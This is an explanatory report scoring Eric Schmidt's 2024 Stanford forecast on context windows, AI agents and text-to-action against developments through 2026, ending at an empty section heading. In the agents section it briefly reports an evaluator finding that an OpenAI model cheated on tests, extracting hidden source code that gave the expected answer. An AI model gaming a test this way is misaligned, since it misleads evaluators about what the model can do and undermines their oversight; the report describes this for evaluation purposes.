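# Eric Schmidt's 2024 Stanford talk and its forecast of AI agents and text-to-action

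## What Schmidt forecast at Stanford, and by when

On 9 April 2024 Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, told a class at Stanford University that three developments in artificial intelligence would appear within a year and together affect the world more than social media had. The first was very large context windows, which let an AI model take in the text of many books at once. The second was agents, AI programs that work through a task over many steps. The third was "text-to-action", Schmidt's name for turning an instruction in ordinary English into a program that a computer runs. Stanford posted a recording in August 2024. Schmidt's remark about remote work at Google drew wide attention, and Stanford soon withdrew the recording at his request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok's IP* (2024).

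### Schmidt and the class

Schmidt stayed on at Google and its parent company Alphabet as executive chairman until 2017 and as technical adviser until 2020. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, from 2016 to 2020 (Harvard Gazette, 2023), and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress. At Stanford he said that an informal group he led had supplied the reasoning behind the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

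He also had money in the outcome. "I essentially invest in everything," he told the class, because he couldn't work out who would win. His holdings included Mistral, a French developer of AI models, and Augment, a start-up that makes AI tools for large teams of programmers. Fortune (2026) reported that he has since launched Bolt Data & Energy, which plans power and data-centre campuses in West Texas. He stood to gain if people believed that AI was about to take off, which is a good reason to hold him to his exact words. It is a weaker reason to think him insincere, because he also predicted "some huge investment bubble" in the same talk, and people promoting their own investments don't usually do that.

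The economist Erik Brynjolfsson taught the course, Econ 295/CS323, with a different guest most weeks. The syllabus, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The AI Awakening* (2024), lists Schmidt for the second session, on Tuesday 9 April at 4:30 pm. He had to leave at 5:15, so the forecast and the students' questions took at most 45 minutes. Near the end of the talk, the speakers mention that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman will visit in two weeks, which confirms the date because Hoffman's session was on 23 April.

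Some press reports were vague or wrong about when Schmidt gave the talk, presumably because the video only surfaced in August. Royle (2024), writing in Fortune on 15 August, called it a "recent lecture". On the same day Crowley, in *Ex-Google CEO's shock U-turn* (2024), wrote that Schmidt had made his comments "this week", when he had made them four months earlier. Counting from August would extend Schmidt's one-year forecast by a third.

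### What the three terms meant

All three developments build on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. These models can answer questions, write code and call other software. They read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can use at once.

Schmidt opened by asking the students for definitions. One explained that a million-token context window lets you ask a question a million words long, though 750,000 words is nearer. Schmidt compared the window to short-term memory. He later said it mattered because a model took 18 months to make, by his reckoning, with six months each for preparation, training and fine-tuning, and so was always out of date. With a long enough window, a user can paste in everything that has happened since and ask about it.

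A student defined an agent as something that carries out a task on your behalf. *The Age of AI*, a machine-made transcript filed under the session's title, gives Schmidt's own definition as "an LLM state in memory", but he almost certainly said "state and memory", which makes more sense. State is a record of how far the work has got, and memory is what the agent keeps from its earlier steps. A bare language model only answers the prompt it is given, whereas an agent can act, check the result and choose what to do next. Schmidt's example was ChemCrow, a chemistry system that proposes hypotheses. A laboratory tests them overnight, and the system adds the results to its knowledge before proposing more.

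A student described text-to-action as having the AI "trigger actions" instead of writing more text. Schmidt shortened this to "language to Python", referring to the programming language used for most AI work, which he said he disliked. A program can operate anything connected to a computer, so a model that can write and run Python can, in principle, carry out any instruction that software can. Schmidt concluded that every person on the planet would have their own obedient programmer.

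### The exchange itself

The video is gone, so the wording comes from speech-recognition transcripts, which disagree in places. After Schmidt tells the class that there are only three leading models, he says "I refuse to say who they are" in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, but in *The Age of AI* he is going to "refute" who they are. The Scraps from the Loft version labels the speakers but leaves out the opening definitions and mixes in a YouTuber's comments. The two transcripts match almost word for word on the sentences that contain the forecast.

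Brynjolfsson began by asking about the near future of AI, which he understood Schmidt to have "defined as the next year or two", apparently in a conversation before class. After defining the three technologies, Schmidt said that "in the next year, you're going to see" all of them. Once companies had "delivered" them "at scale", he said, they would have an impact that nobody yet understood, "much bigger than the horrific impact we've had by social media, in my view".

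He then described the world in which everyone has a programmer. According to Scraps from the Loft, the interviewer, Brynjolfsson, said that this was all within the next year or two, and Schmidt replied, "Very soon." But Birmingham's *Ex-Google chief Eric Schmidt says AI's impact over two years will be profound* (2024) presents the first remark as the end of Schmidt's own sentence and bases its headline on it. The Scraps from the Loft version is more believable, since the remark repeats Brynjolfsson's opening phrase and "Very soon" sounds like an answer to somebody else. If it is right, Schmidt accepted a two-year limit that Brynjolfsson proposed, but never stated one in his own words that afternoon.

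He finished the thought by saying he was "quite convinced it's the union of those three things" that would happen in the next wave.

### The slower version in Noema

Six weeks later, on 21 May 2024, the magazine Noema published *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview in which Schmidt named the same three developments but allowed much more time. He told Nathan Gardels that they would "profoundly change the world very quickly". He estimated that this would take "three or four years", because new models came out every 12 to 18 months.

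The two statements are about slightly different things, so both could be true. The one year at Stanford is the time until people see the technologies, while the three or four years in Noema are the time until the technologies change the world. This reading fits context windows and text-to-action fairly well. Schmidt told Gardels that people were making context windows infinitely long "this year" and that text-to-action was "already beginning to happen". The reading doesn't fit agents, because he told the Stanford class one year but said in the interview that agents with the abilities he had described would come "in the next few years". He expected agents to be working together, with humans no longer able to follow what they are doing, "within five years, not 10".

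The interview was published on 21 May but may have taken place before the class, so it may not reflect second thoughts about what Schmidt said there.

If agents were clumsy in April 2025 and good by April 2026, Schmidt's one-year forecast at Stanford was a year too early, but his forecast of three or four years in the Noema interview was right with time to spare. Nobody can yet call the Noema forecast wrong, since it runs from May 2024 to May 2027 or May 2028. A forecaster who has given two dates shouldn't get to choose between them afterwards. The Stanford forecast is the one to score because it is more exact and easier to fail. The interview still suggests that Schmidt wasn't firmly committed to the one-year date.

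### How to score it

What Schmidt said at Stanford breaks into four claims, and only half of them come with a date.

| Claim | Schmidt's words | Date to check |
|---|---|---|
| Long context windows, agents and text-to-action each arrive | "In the next year, you're going to see" them | 9 April 2025 |
| They combine | "the union of those three things" makes "the next wave" | 9 April 2026, the outer limit of the question he was answering |
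| Companies deliver them at scale | "When they are delivered at scale" | None |
| The effect is greater than that of social media | "Much bigger", "in my view" | None |

If the technologies only had to exist, Schmidt's forecast of their arrival would already have been true when he made it, which makes that test too easy. He told the class that Anthropic's models already took 200,000 tokens and that people were "now building" agents. He also described a hackathon where the winning team typed an instruction to fly a drone between two towers, and the model wrote Python that did it in a simulator.

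A fairer test is whether ordinary customers could use each thing on 9 April 2025. For context windows, the threshold can be the million tokens he asked the students to explain, although his own example of feeding a model 20 books would take about two million if the books were of ordinary length. Agents and text-to-action also need a standard of reliability. Schmidt spoke of a programmer "that actually does what you want", and an agent that needs a person to check every step doesn't meet that standard. When a student pressed him on how anyone would get AI to do what they want, he replied that you had to assume that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) would become less of a problem and that there would be tests to show whether the system had succeeded.

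The combination is harder to pin down, because Schmidt never quite explained it. When a student asked why it was important to have the three together, he gave a separate benefit for each: recent information from the context window, faster chemistry from agents, and cheap programmers from text-to-action. He came closer to connecting them in the interview with Gardels, where he described feeding a model's answer back in and asking for the next step, over and over, which only works if the context window is long enough to hold everything so far. So the context window lets an agent keep going, and text-to-action lets it do something at each step. The test is therefore whether, by 9 April 2026, customers could use a single system that worked through a long task in this way, writing and running its own programs as it went.

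Schmidt gave no deadline for delivery at scale, and no number of users or other measure of scale. Strictly, "when they are delivered at scale" is a condition on the sentence that follows, not a prediction. His later remarks suggest when he thought it was happening. In a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed and dated 24 March 2026, about two weeks before the two-year mark, Schmidt described what he called the San Francisco consensus: "This is the year of agents", with their use growing at an enormous rate. That puts widespread use in the second year after the Stanford talk, or just beyond it. Figures on use can show how far delivery had got by either mark, but the forecast sets no threshold to compare them with.

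The comparison with social media can't be scored, because Schmidt didn't say what he was measuring, or whether an effect "much bigger" than a "horrific" one would itself be horrific. He also said that no one understood the scale of the effect yet. After he left, Brynjolfsson told the students that the effect may not follow soon after the technology. He said he was hearing similar things about agents from other people and would defer to them on the technology. But when factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors, output per worker barely moved for about 30 years, until engineers redesigned the factory around many small motors instead of one big one. He expected AI to need some of the same reorganising, though he granted that tools like ChatGPT were spreading faster. In March 2026, Schmidt estimated that the world was "10 or 15% into the impacts".

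## Very large context windows

Developers publish the size of their context windows, which makes this the easiest part of Schmidt's forecast to check. He told the class that windows were growing fast, with Anthropic at 200,000 tokens and heading for a million, another developer (probably Google) "going to 10" million, and OpenAI presumably pursuing a similar goal. He valued long windows as short-term memory and as a way to tell a model about recent events, but he also said that a model given the text of 20 books "forgets the middle".

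Google estimates that 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words, fewer than the million words Schmidt mentioned to Gardels. If a book has 75,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, Anthropic's context window in April 2024 could hold two books, and a million-token window can hold ten.

### Why long windows are expensive

Schmidt said he was shocked that context windows had become so long, because they are "hard to serve, hard to calculate". Both problems come from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others.

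Each layer of the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, then blends their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. This is how the word "it" can pick up information from a noun three pages earlier. Because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Whedon, of the start-up Subquadratic, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that doubling the input takes four times the computing. Going from 200,000 tokens to a million multiplies the comparisons by 25, and going from a million to ten million multiplies them by another 100. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the length, so total computing grows more slowly than the square of the length until the text is very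 long.

Users can notice the difference as a delay before the model's first word. Epoch AI, a research group, measured this delay and found that with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, each extra block of text added more delay than the one before. With Anthropic's Claude models, each extra block added about the same amount.

Long windows also use a lot of memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them instead of computing them again for every new word. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (parallel sets of keys and values), 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs

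2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 is there because every head stores both a key and a value. That is about 328 kilobytes per token, or about 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when Schmidt spoke, has 80 gigabytes of memory. One user's million-token prompt would fill four of them and spill on to a fifth, before counting the model itself. Ten million tokens would take 41.

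Storing keys and values does make it cheaper to reread text, and agents reread their history at every step. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists fresh input for its most capable model at $8 per million tokens and stored ("cached") input at $0.40. At those prices, reading 200,000 tokens of history at each of 100 steps would cost about $8 with stored input instead of $160 with fresh input.

### From one million tokens to ten

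Million-token windows already existed when Schmidt spoke. On 15 February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis announced a limited preview of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model*. Its standard window was 128,000 tokens, but a limited group of developers and business customers could use a million. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 models, released in March, could take up to a million tokens but offered 200,000 at first. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 128,000, and Gemini 1.0, which Google already offered to developers generally, took 32,000.

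On the day of the talk, Konzelmann and Li (2024) announced on Google's developer blog that Gemini 1.5 Pro was open to developers in more than 180 countries. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that there was no waiting list, that Europe and the UK seemed to be left out, and that input cost $7 per million tokens. A developer with access could send a million-token prompt that day for $7, so the first part of Schmidt's one-year forecast had already come true, judged on size alone.

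The main change over the next two years was that the other two companies he mentioned caught up. The table lists the largest window each company made generally available to developers.

| Date | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the talk | 32,000 | 200,000 | 128,000 |
| 9 April 2025 | 2 million | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 9 April 2026 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| December 2026 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

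Google had doubled Gemini 1.5 Pro's window to two million tokens in June 2024, enough for Schmidt's 20 books. It later retired that model, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists the successor's window as 1,048,576 tokens. OpenAI's first million-token model, GPT-4.1, came out five days after the one-year mark. Anthropic followed in August 2025, and Willison (2025) welcomed its "catching up".

By the two-year mark, million-token context windows were ordinary. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced the end of the surcharge for long prompts, so each token in a 900,000-token request costs the same as in a 9,000-token one. On 13 March, the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI still charged more above 272,000 tokens and Google above 200,000.

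Since then the leading companies' context windows have hardly grown. Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens, Anthropic lists a million for its current models, and OpenAI lists 1,050,000. OpenAI's figure includes room for the answer, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum prompt of 922,000 tokens for that model. Free users may get far less. AI Toolbox puts the free Gemini app at 32,000 tokens, about a third of a book.

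A ten-million-token window was on offer four days before Schmidt's year was up. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout with what Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, called a "claimed" window of that size. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta said that processing even 1.4 million tokens took eight H100 chips, and early users on Reddit reported that the model got worse from 32,000 tokens onwards. aicentral, in *The million token models*, cites independent testing that puts the decline much later, past one million. Reddit complaints are poor evidence, and the two figures may measure different things, but both are far below ten million. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists "length generalization" among Scout's design features, which means relying on the model handling texts longer than those it was trained on, and Scout may have fallen short there.

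Other developers achieved longer context windows in the laboratory than in their products. Google had run Gemini on ten million tokens before the talk, but Nikolay Savinov, one of the lead researchers, said this was "already close to the thermal limit" of Google's chips (Gartenberg, 2024, *What is a long context window?*). In August 2024 the start-up Magic announced a prototype with a window of 100 million tokens. According to LLM Reference's *Concepts & capability filters*, it was never released. In May 2026, a month after the two-year mark, Subquadratic opened a private beta of SubQ, a model with a 12-million-token window that avoids comparing every token with every other. The company reported a score of 95% on RULER, a standard long-context test, but at 128,000 tokens, about 1% of that window. None of these results shows that a generally available model can make good use of ten million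 tokens.

### Does it forget the middle?

A model can accept a long text and still use it badly. Liu, Lin and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), nine months before the talk. Several of them worked at Stanford, and Schmidt told the class that he had been talking to one of them, Percy Liang, "the other day", so he may well have got the point from Liang.

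"Lost in the Middle" tested language models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, giving them 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each question. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were on related subjects. The models did best when the passage with the answer came first or last and worst when it was in between. Moving that passage could lower the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, the model's lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages, when it relied on what it had learned in training. Versions of the same models with longer context windows were no better at using the same text.

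Schmidt applied this finding to 20 books, which is far more text than the study tested. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so even 30 of them came to about 3,000 tokens, or a few pages of print. The effect also wasn't universal. When Liu and colleagues asked models to look up one random identifier in a list of up to 300, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the identifier was.

Newer models soon produced different results. In Google's own test, from February 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a fact hidden in up to a million tokens 99% of the time. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the position experiment at up to 128,000 tokens, placing the answer at six depths. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end of the input, and with long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

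Finding a stray fact is also much easier than what Schmidt described, which was to read 20 books and "tell me what they said". Two later tests are harder. In one, MRCR, a long artificial conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for poems on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the third, so it has to keep similar items apart and in order. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the second version of this test at a million tokens, the best score among leading models in March 2026. Even though Anthropic chose which test to report for its own model, the score is well below the 99% Google reported on the easier test two years before.

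In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that Willison includes in his notes on long context, a model gets a document and a copy with some lines removed, and has to identify the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the one-year mark, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms, with inputs that averaged only 5,000 tokens. The test's designers suggest that the attention mechanism is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no key for the model to match, in which case a bigger window wouldn't have helped.

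### Recent events and other kinds of memory

Schmidt's main argument for long windows was that models are always out of date. The delay between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release is now shorter than the 18 months he allowed for making a model, though it varies. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of November 2025, a gap of ten months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes a model released in September 2026 with training data that ran to June.

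Even a three-month gap leaves out yesterday's news, so Schmidt was right that new facts have to come in through the window. But the window doesn't have to be very large. Twenty news articles of 1,000 words each come to about 27,000 tokens, which GPT-4 could already take when he spoke. Choosing the right 20 articles is harder, and search engines do that. In a method called retrieval, software searches the web or a private collection for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt, and the model answers from those. In 2023, Liu and colleagues described commercial products that already worked this way, such as Microsoft's Bing Chat. Retrieval remained in use after million-token windows arrived. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, for the model released in November 2025, lists web search and file search as features along with the long window. Search, the business Schmidt had run for a decade,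 contributes more than a long window to making a model "current like Google", the benefit he credited to long windows in his talk.

Agents have a different problem because much of what they need to remember is their own work. Every file they open and every result they receive takes up space in the window. When the window is nearly full, the model can summarize the earlier steps, and the software then deletes the originals. Developers call this compaction. An agent can also save its plan and findings to a file and reopen it later. Harvey (2026), in *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*, mocked workarounds of this kind: "chunk it, summarize it, pre-search it, pray."

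Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across "millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its results by using its own notes. Its context window holds at most one million tokens, so it can't hold all of such a task at once.

Long windows are still useful for agents, because a summary has to be written before it is clear which details will matter, and a search finds only what the agent looks for. One customer quoted by Anthropic described an agent that used more than 100,000 tokens searching logs and source code for the cause of a fault, then lost the details to compaction and went "in circles". Another had to split large code changes to fit a 200,000-token window, and the agent lost track of the dependencies between files. A third raised its limit from 200,000 tokens to 500,000 and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall, perhaps because it no longer had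 to reread what it had lost. Anthropic picked these comments to sell the longer window, but even so, one customer reported that its agents compacted their history only 15% less often with a million tokens available.

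## Agents and text-to-action

Schmidt presented agents and text-to-action as separate technologies, but developers soon combined them, because agents do much of their work by writing and running code. It therefore makes more sense to test the two forecasts together.

### How an agent works

ChemCrow, the chemistry agent Schmidt described to the class, is a good example because its designers published each step. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a list of 18 tools and told it to alternate between reasoning and using a tool. In one run, a user asked for the synthesis of an insect repellent. The model wrote its next step, the name of a tool and the input for it. The software around the model paused its output, ran the tool and pasted the result into the prompt, and the model continued.

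ChemCrow chose the repellent DEET, converted its name into a notation that chemistry software can read, got a recipe from a planning program and sent it to a robotic laboratory run by IBM, where a robot made the DEET. The laboratory's software checks each recipe and may reject it with a message such as "not enough solvent", in which case ChemCrow changes the recipe and tries again until it passes.

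Later agents follow the same loop of goal, plan, action, result, test and correction. The big change is that they can run code, so they can write a tool they lack instead of being limited to a fixed set of 18. ChemCrow already did some of this. When asked to help find a new light-absorbing molecule, it cleaned a dataset and trained a small machine-learning model on it.

Even a low error rate makes an agent likely to fail at long jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. It will finish a 100-step job 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step job only about once in 23,000 attempts. If a test after each step catches nine mistakes in ten and the agent fixes them, its success rate on the 1,000-step job rises to 37%. Schmidt told the class that people expected models to manage a thousand steps of reasoning within a few years. His two conditions,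 fewer hallucinations and a test of success, would both improve these odds.

Tools helped reduce hallucinations. Expert chemists preferred answers from ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4 chemistry tools, to those from GPT-4 alone, especially on harder tasks. Evaluating the answers reliably was harder. When Bran and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same answers, it rated its own fluent but often wrong answers above ChemCrow's.

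Newer models can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

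### ChemCrow and its successors

The published ChemCrow was quite different from the system Schmidt described, which learned from its own experiments on proteins. GPT-4 learned nothing new, and the tools supplied most of the specialist chemistry. ChemCrow worked on small molecules. The four compounds the robot made were already known, but the light-absorbing molecule was new. Its absorption peaked at 336 nanometres, against a target of 369, and Bran and colleagues describe no second round in which ChemCrow learned from the miss.

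Schmidt may have confused the tool with the plans of the nonprofit he was funding. He didn't name the nonprofit, but it was almost certainly FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation that he backs. Andrew White, one of ChemCrow's designers, co-founded it in 2023.

FutureHouse's later work is closer to what Schmidt described. In May 2025 it announced Robin, a group of agents that searched the literature for drugs that might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and used them to choose the next candidates. It settled on ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which had the desired effect on cells in a dish but is still a long way from being a treatment for the disease. In November 2025 a company spun out of FutureHouse released Kosmos, which reads papers and writes analysis code for up to 12 hours at a time. Independent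 scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports accurate, so users still have to check them for errors.

### From demonstrations to products

Schmidt was right that people were already building agents. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes ChemCrow and a second system, which planned and ran chemical reactions by searching the web, reading documents and executing code. Four weeks before the talk, the start-up Cognition demonstrated Devin, a coding agent that fixed about 14% of a set of real software bugs.

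Companies were selling agents within a year of Schmidt's talk. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to American subscribers paying $200 a month. In February Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which edits a programmer's files and runs the tests.

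These agents weren't yet the programmer "that actually does what you want". OSWorld, a benchmark published two days after the talk, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. People complete about 72% of them. The best model in April 2024 completed 12%, and the model behind Operator completed 38% in January 2025. Within two years of the talk, the best models scored about as well as people on a revised version of the test.

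### How long a task can agents complete?

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of progress on longer tasks. It is the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure using software tasks.

| Date | Leading model with a METR estimate | Time horizon at 50% success |
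|---|---|---|
| Just before the talk | Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes |
| 9 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| 9 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

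The table shows growth of roughly 12 times in the first year after the talk and 14 times in the second, but the second year's progress was probably much greater than these figures suggest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Much of the first year's growth was within the 2-to-30-minute range.

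The later figures are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to challenge it. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Even at the bottom of Cotra's range, Opus 4.6's horizon was six times that of the best model a year earlier.

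Some well-informed people expected much slower progress. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that agents didn't work yet and would need about a decade. He argued that they weren't clever enough, were poor at using computers and couldn't remember what people told them. Four months later he wrote that coding agents had begun to work in December. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. She had given it only a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, and METR's November figure is close to that, at about a work week.

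### Benchmarks and real work

Karpathy forecast that an agent able to do an employee's job would take a decade, and on that he may yet prove closer to the truth. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

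OpenAI's own staff see a similar gap. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a horizon of at most a few hours on real work, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

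The gap looks even wider at a higher standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam's comparison is probably too harsh because staff may give agents impossible tasks, a problem he discusses himself. If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. But people do ask for impossible or badly explained things at work, so an agent that can't cope with such requests still needs a supervisor.

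### The command to copy TikTok

Schmidt's most ambitious example was a single command to copy TikTok, take its users and music, add the speaker's preferences, finish in 30 seconds, release the copy, and try something different if it isn't viral within an hour.

Agents can now do most of the programming. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a test in which Epoch AI left Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to work alone for 14 hours. It built a software package that would have taken a person between 2 and 17 weeks, and the computing cost $251. This comes close to the cheap programmer Schmidt promised, but it took 14 hours rather than the 30 seconds he described. A small imitation of TikTok with a feed of videos would take far less time. A service for millions of people would also need servers, moderators and a recommendation system, which works well only after it has data on what people watch.

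Adding someone's preferences is easy, and copying music files is technically easy too, though using them lawfully requires the rights holders' permission. Users are much harder to take, because they stay where their friends and favourite performers are. An agent can advertise to them, but it can't move them across by writing code.

The hourly revision looks like the agent loop, since software can count users and try again. But the count is a poor guide to what should change. "Not enough solvent" identified what ChemCrow had to fix, whereas a new app with 12 users after an hour could have a bad design, a bad name or bad luck. Apple and Google also review phone apps before publishing them, so an hour may not be long enough to release one.

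### Programmers' productivity

Schmidt also told the class that programmers' productivity would "at least double", without saying when. The best early evidence showed a slowdown instead. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for about half the tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, so developers' own estimates of such gains are unreliable.

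The trial covers experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, so it provides little evidence about beginners or later agents. The results of METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit and shows how attached to the tools they had become.

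METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers later evidence of a doubling, though in the pace of AI progress. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, programming may have sped up even more, since experiments still have to wait for computer time. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and few companies use agents as heavily. Schmidt's doubling is therefore plausible at the leading AI companies but unproven for programmers in general.

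Agents have also changed who can program. After Schmidt left the class, Brynjolfsson said that AI helped moderately good programmers most and was little use to people who couldn't read the code. By 2026, according to One Useful Thing, a study of Claude Code users had found that people in other professions succeeded at coding tasks about as often as software engineers, and that knowing the subject mattered more than being an engineer. That supports Schmidt's idea of a programmer for everyone, at least for people who know what they want built.

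### Programmers' jobs and wider use

Schmidt made a bolder forecast on 10 April 2025, one day after the one-year mark. He told a conference in Washington that the industry expected AI to replace "the vast majority of programmers" within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. It failed as a forecast about jobs. Even OpenAI, which makes the agents, still relied on people after the deadline. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that works under human direction, with people still setting priorities and judging the results.

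The forecast is more accurate if "replace" means only that AI writes the code. One Useful Thing describes work at OpenAI as increasingly about managing agents. A quarter of the staff run at least four at once every week, and the legal and personnel departments have adopted them almost as quickly as the programmers have. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI is not a typical employer, so these figures illustrate heavy use but can't establish that agents have been "delivered at scale".

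Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported in August 2025 that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while older developers kept their jobs. Agents can't explain much of the decline, because it began long before agents worked well.

Schmidt's more recent estimate is far lower. In October 2026 he guessed that a company with 10,000 employees has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need" (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). He was talking about roughly a fifth of the workforce, mainly people who coordinate other people's work. His evidence was a friend who had laid off 20% of his staff. Schmidt owned about 1% of Anthropic, which sells the agents that would do the work instead.

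## Remote work, Google's lag and the withdrawn video

Schmidt's few sentences about Google got far more attention than his forecast. Stanford's School of Engineering posted the recording on YouTube on Tuesday 13 August 2024 (Shibu, Entrepreneur), and it had more than 40,000 views by Wednesday afternoon (Royle, 2024, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt apologizes for remote-work rant against old employer*). A clip of the remarks about Google drew 1.4 million views on social media (Tech Newsday, 2024, *Former Google CEO blames “work life balance” for Google’s AI missteps*). Stanford then made the video private, and Schmidt told The Wall Street Journal that he had asked for this.

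He also told the newspaper, "I misspoke about Google and their work hours," and said he regretted the error. He didn't say what the error was. Taken literally, his statement withdrew a claim about how long Google's staff work, but not his claim that Google lost its lead because they worked from home.

Viewers had already saved the recording and transcribed it with speech-recognition software before the YouTube video was made private, so copies and transcripts stayed in circulation.

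Stanford published the talk on its own channel, and the copies came from that public version, so the talk was not leaked. Schmidt also knew about the camera. At one point he told the class not to quote him, and somebody reminded him that he was being filmed. He may not have expected Stanford to post the video four months later, which would help explain why he asked not to be quoted.

### "Clean the mess up"

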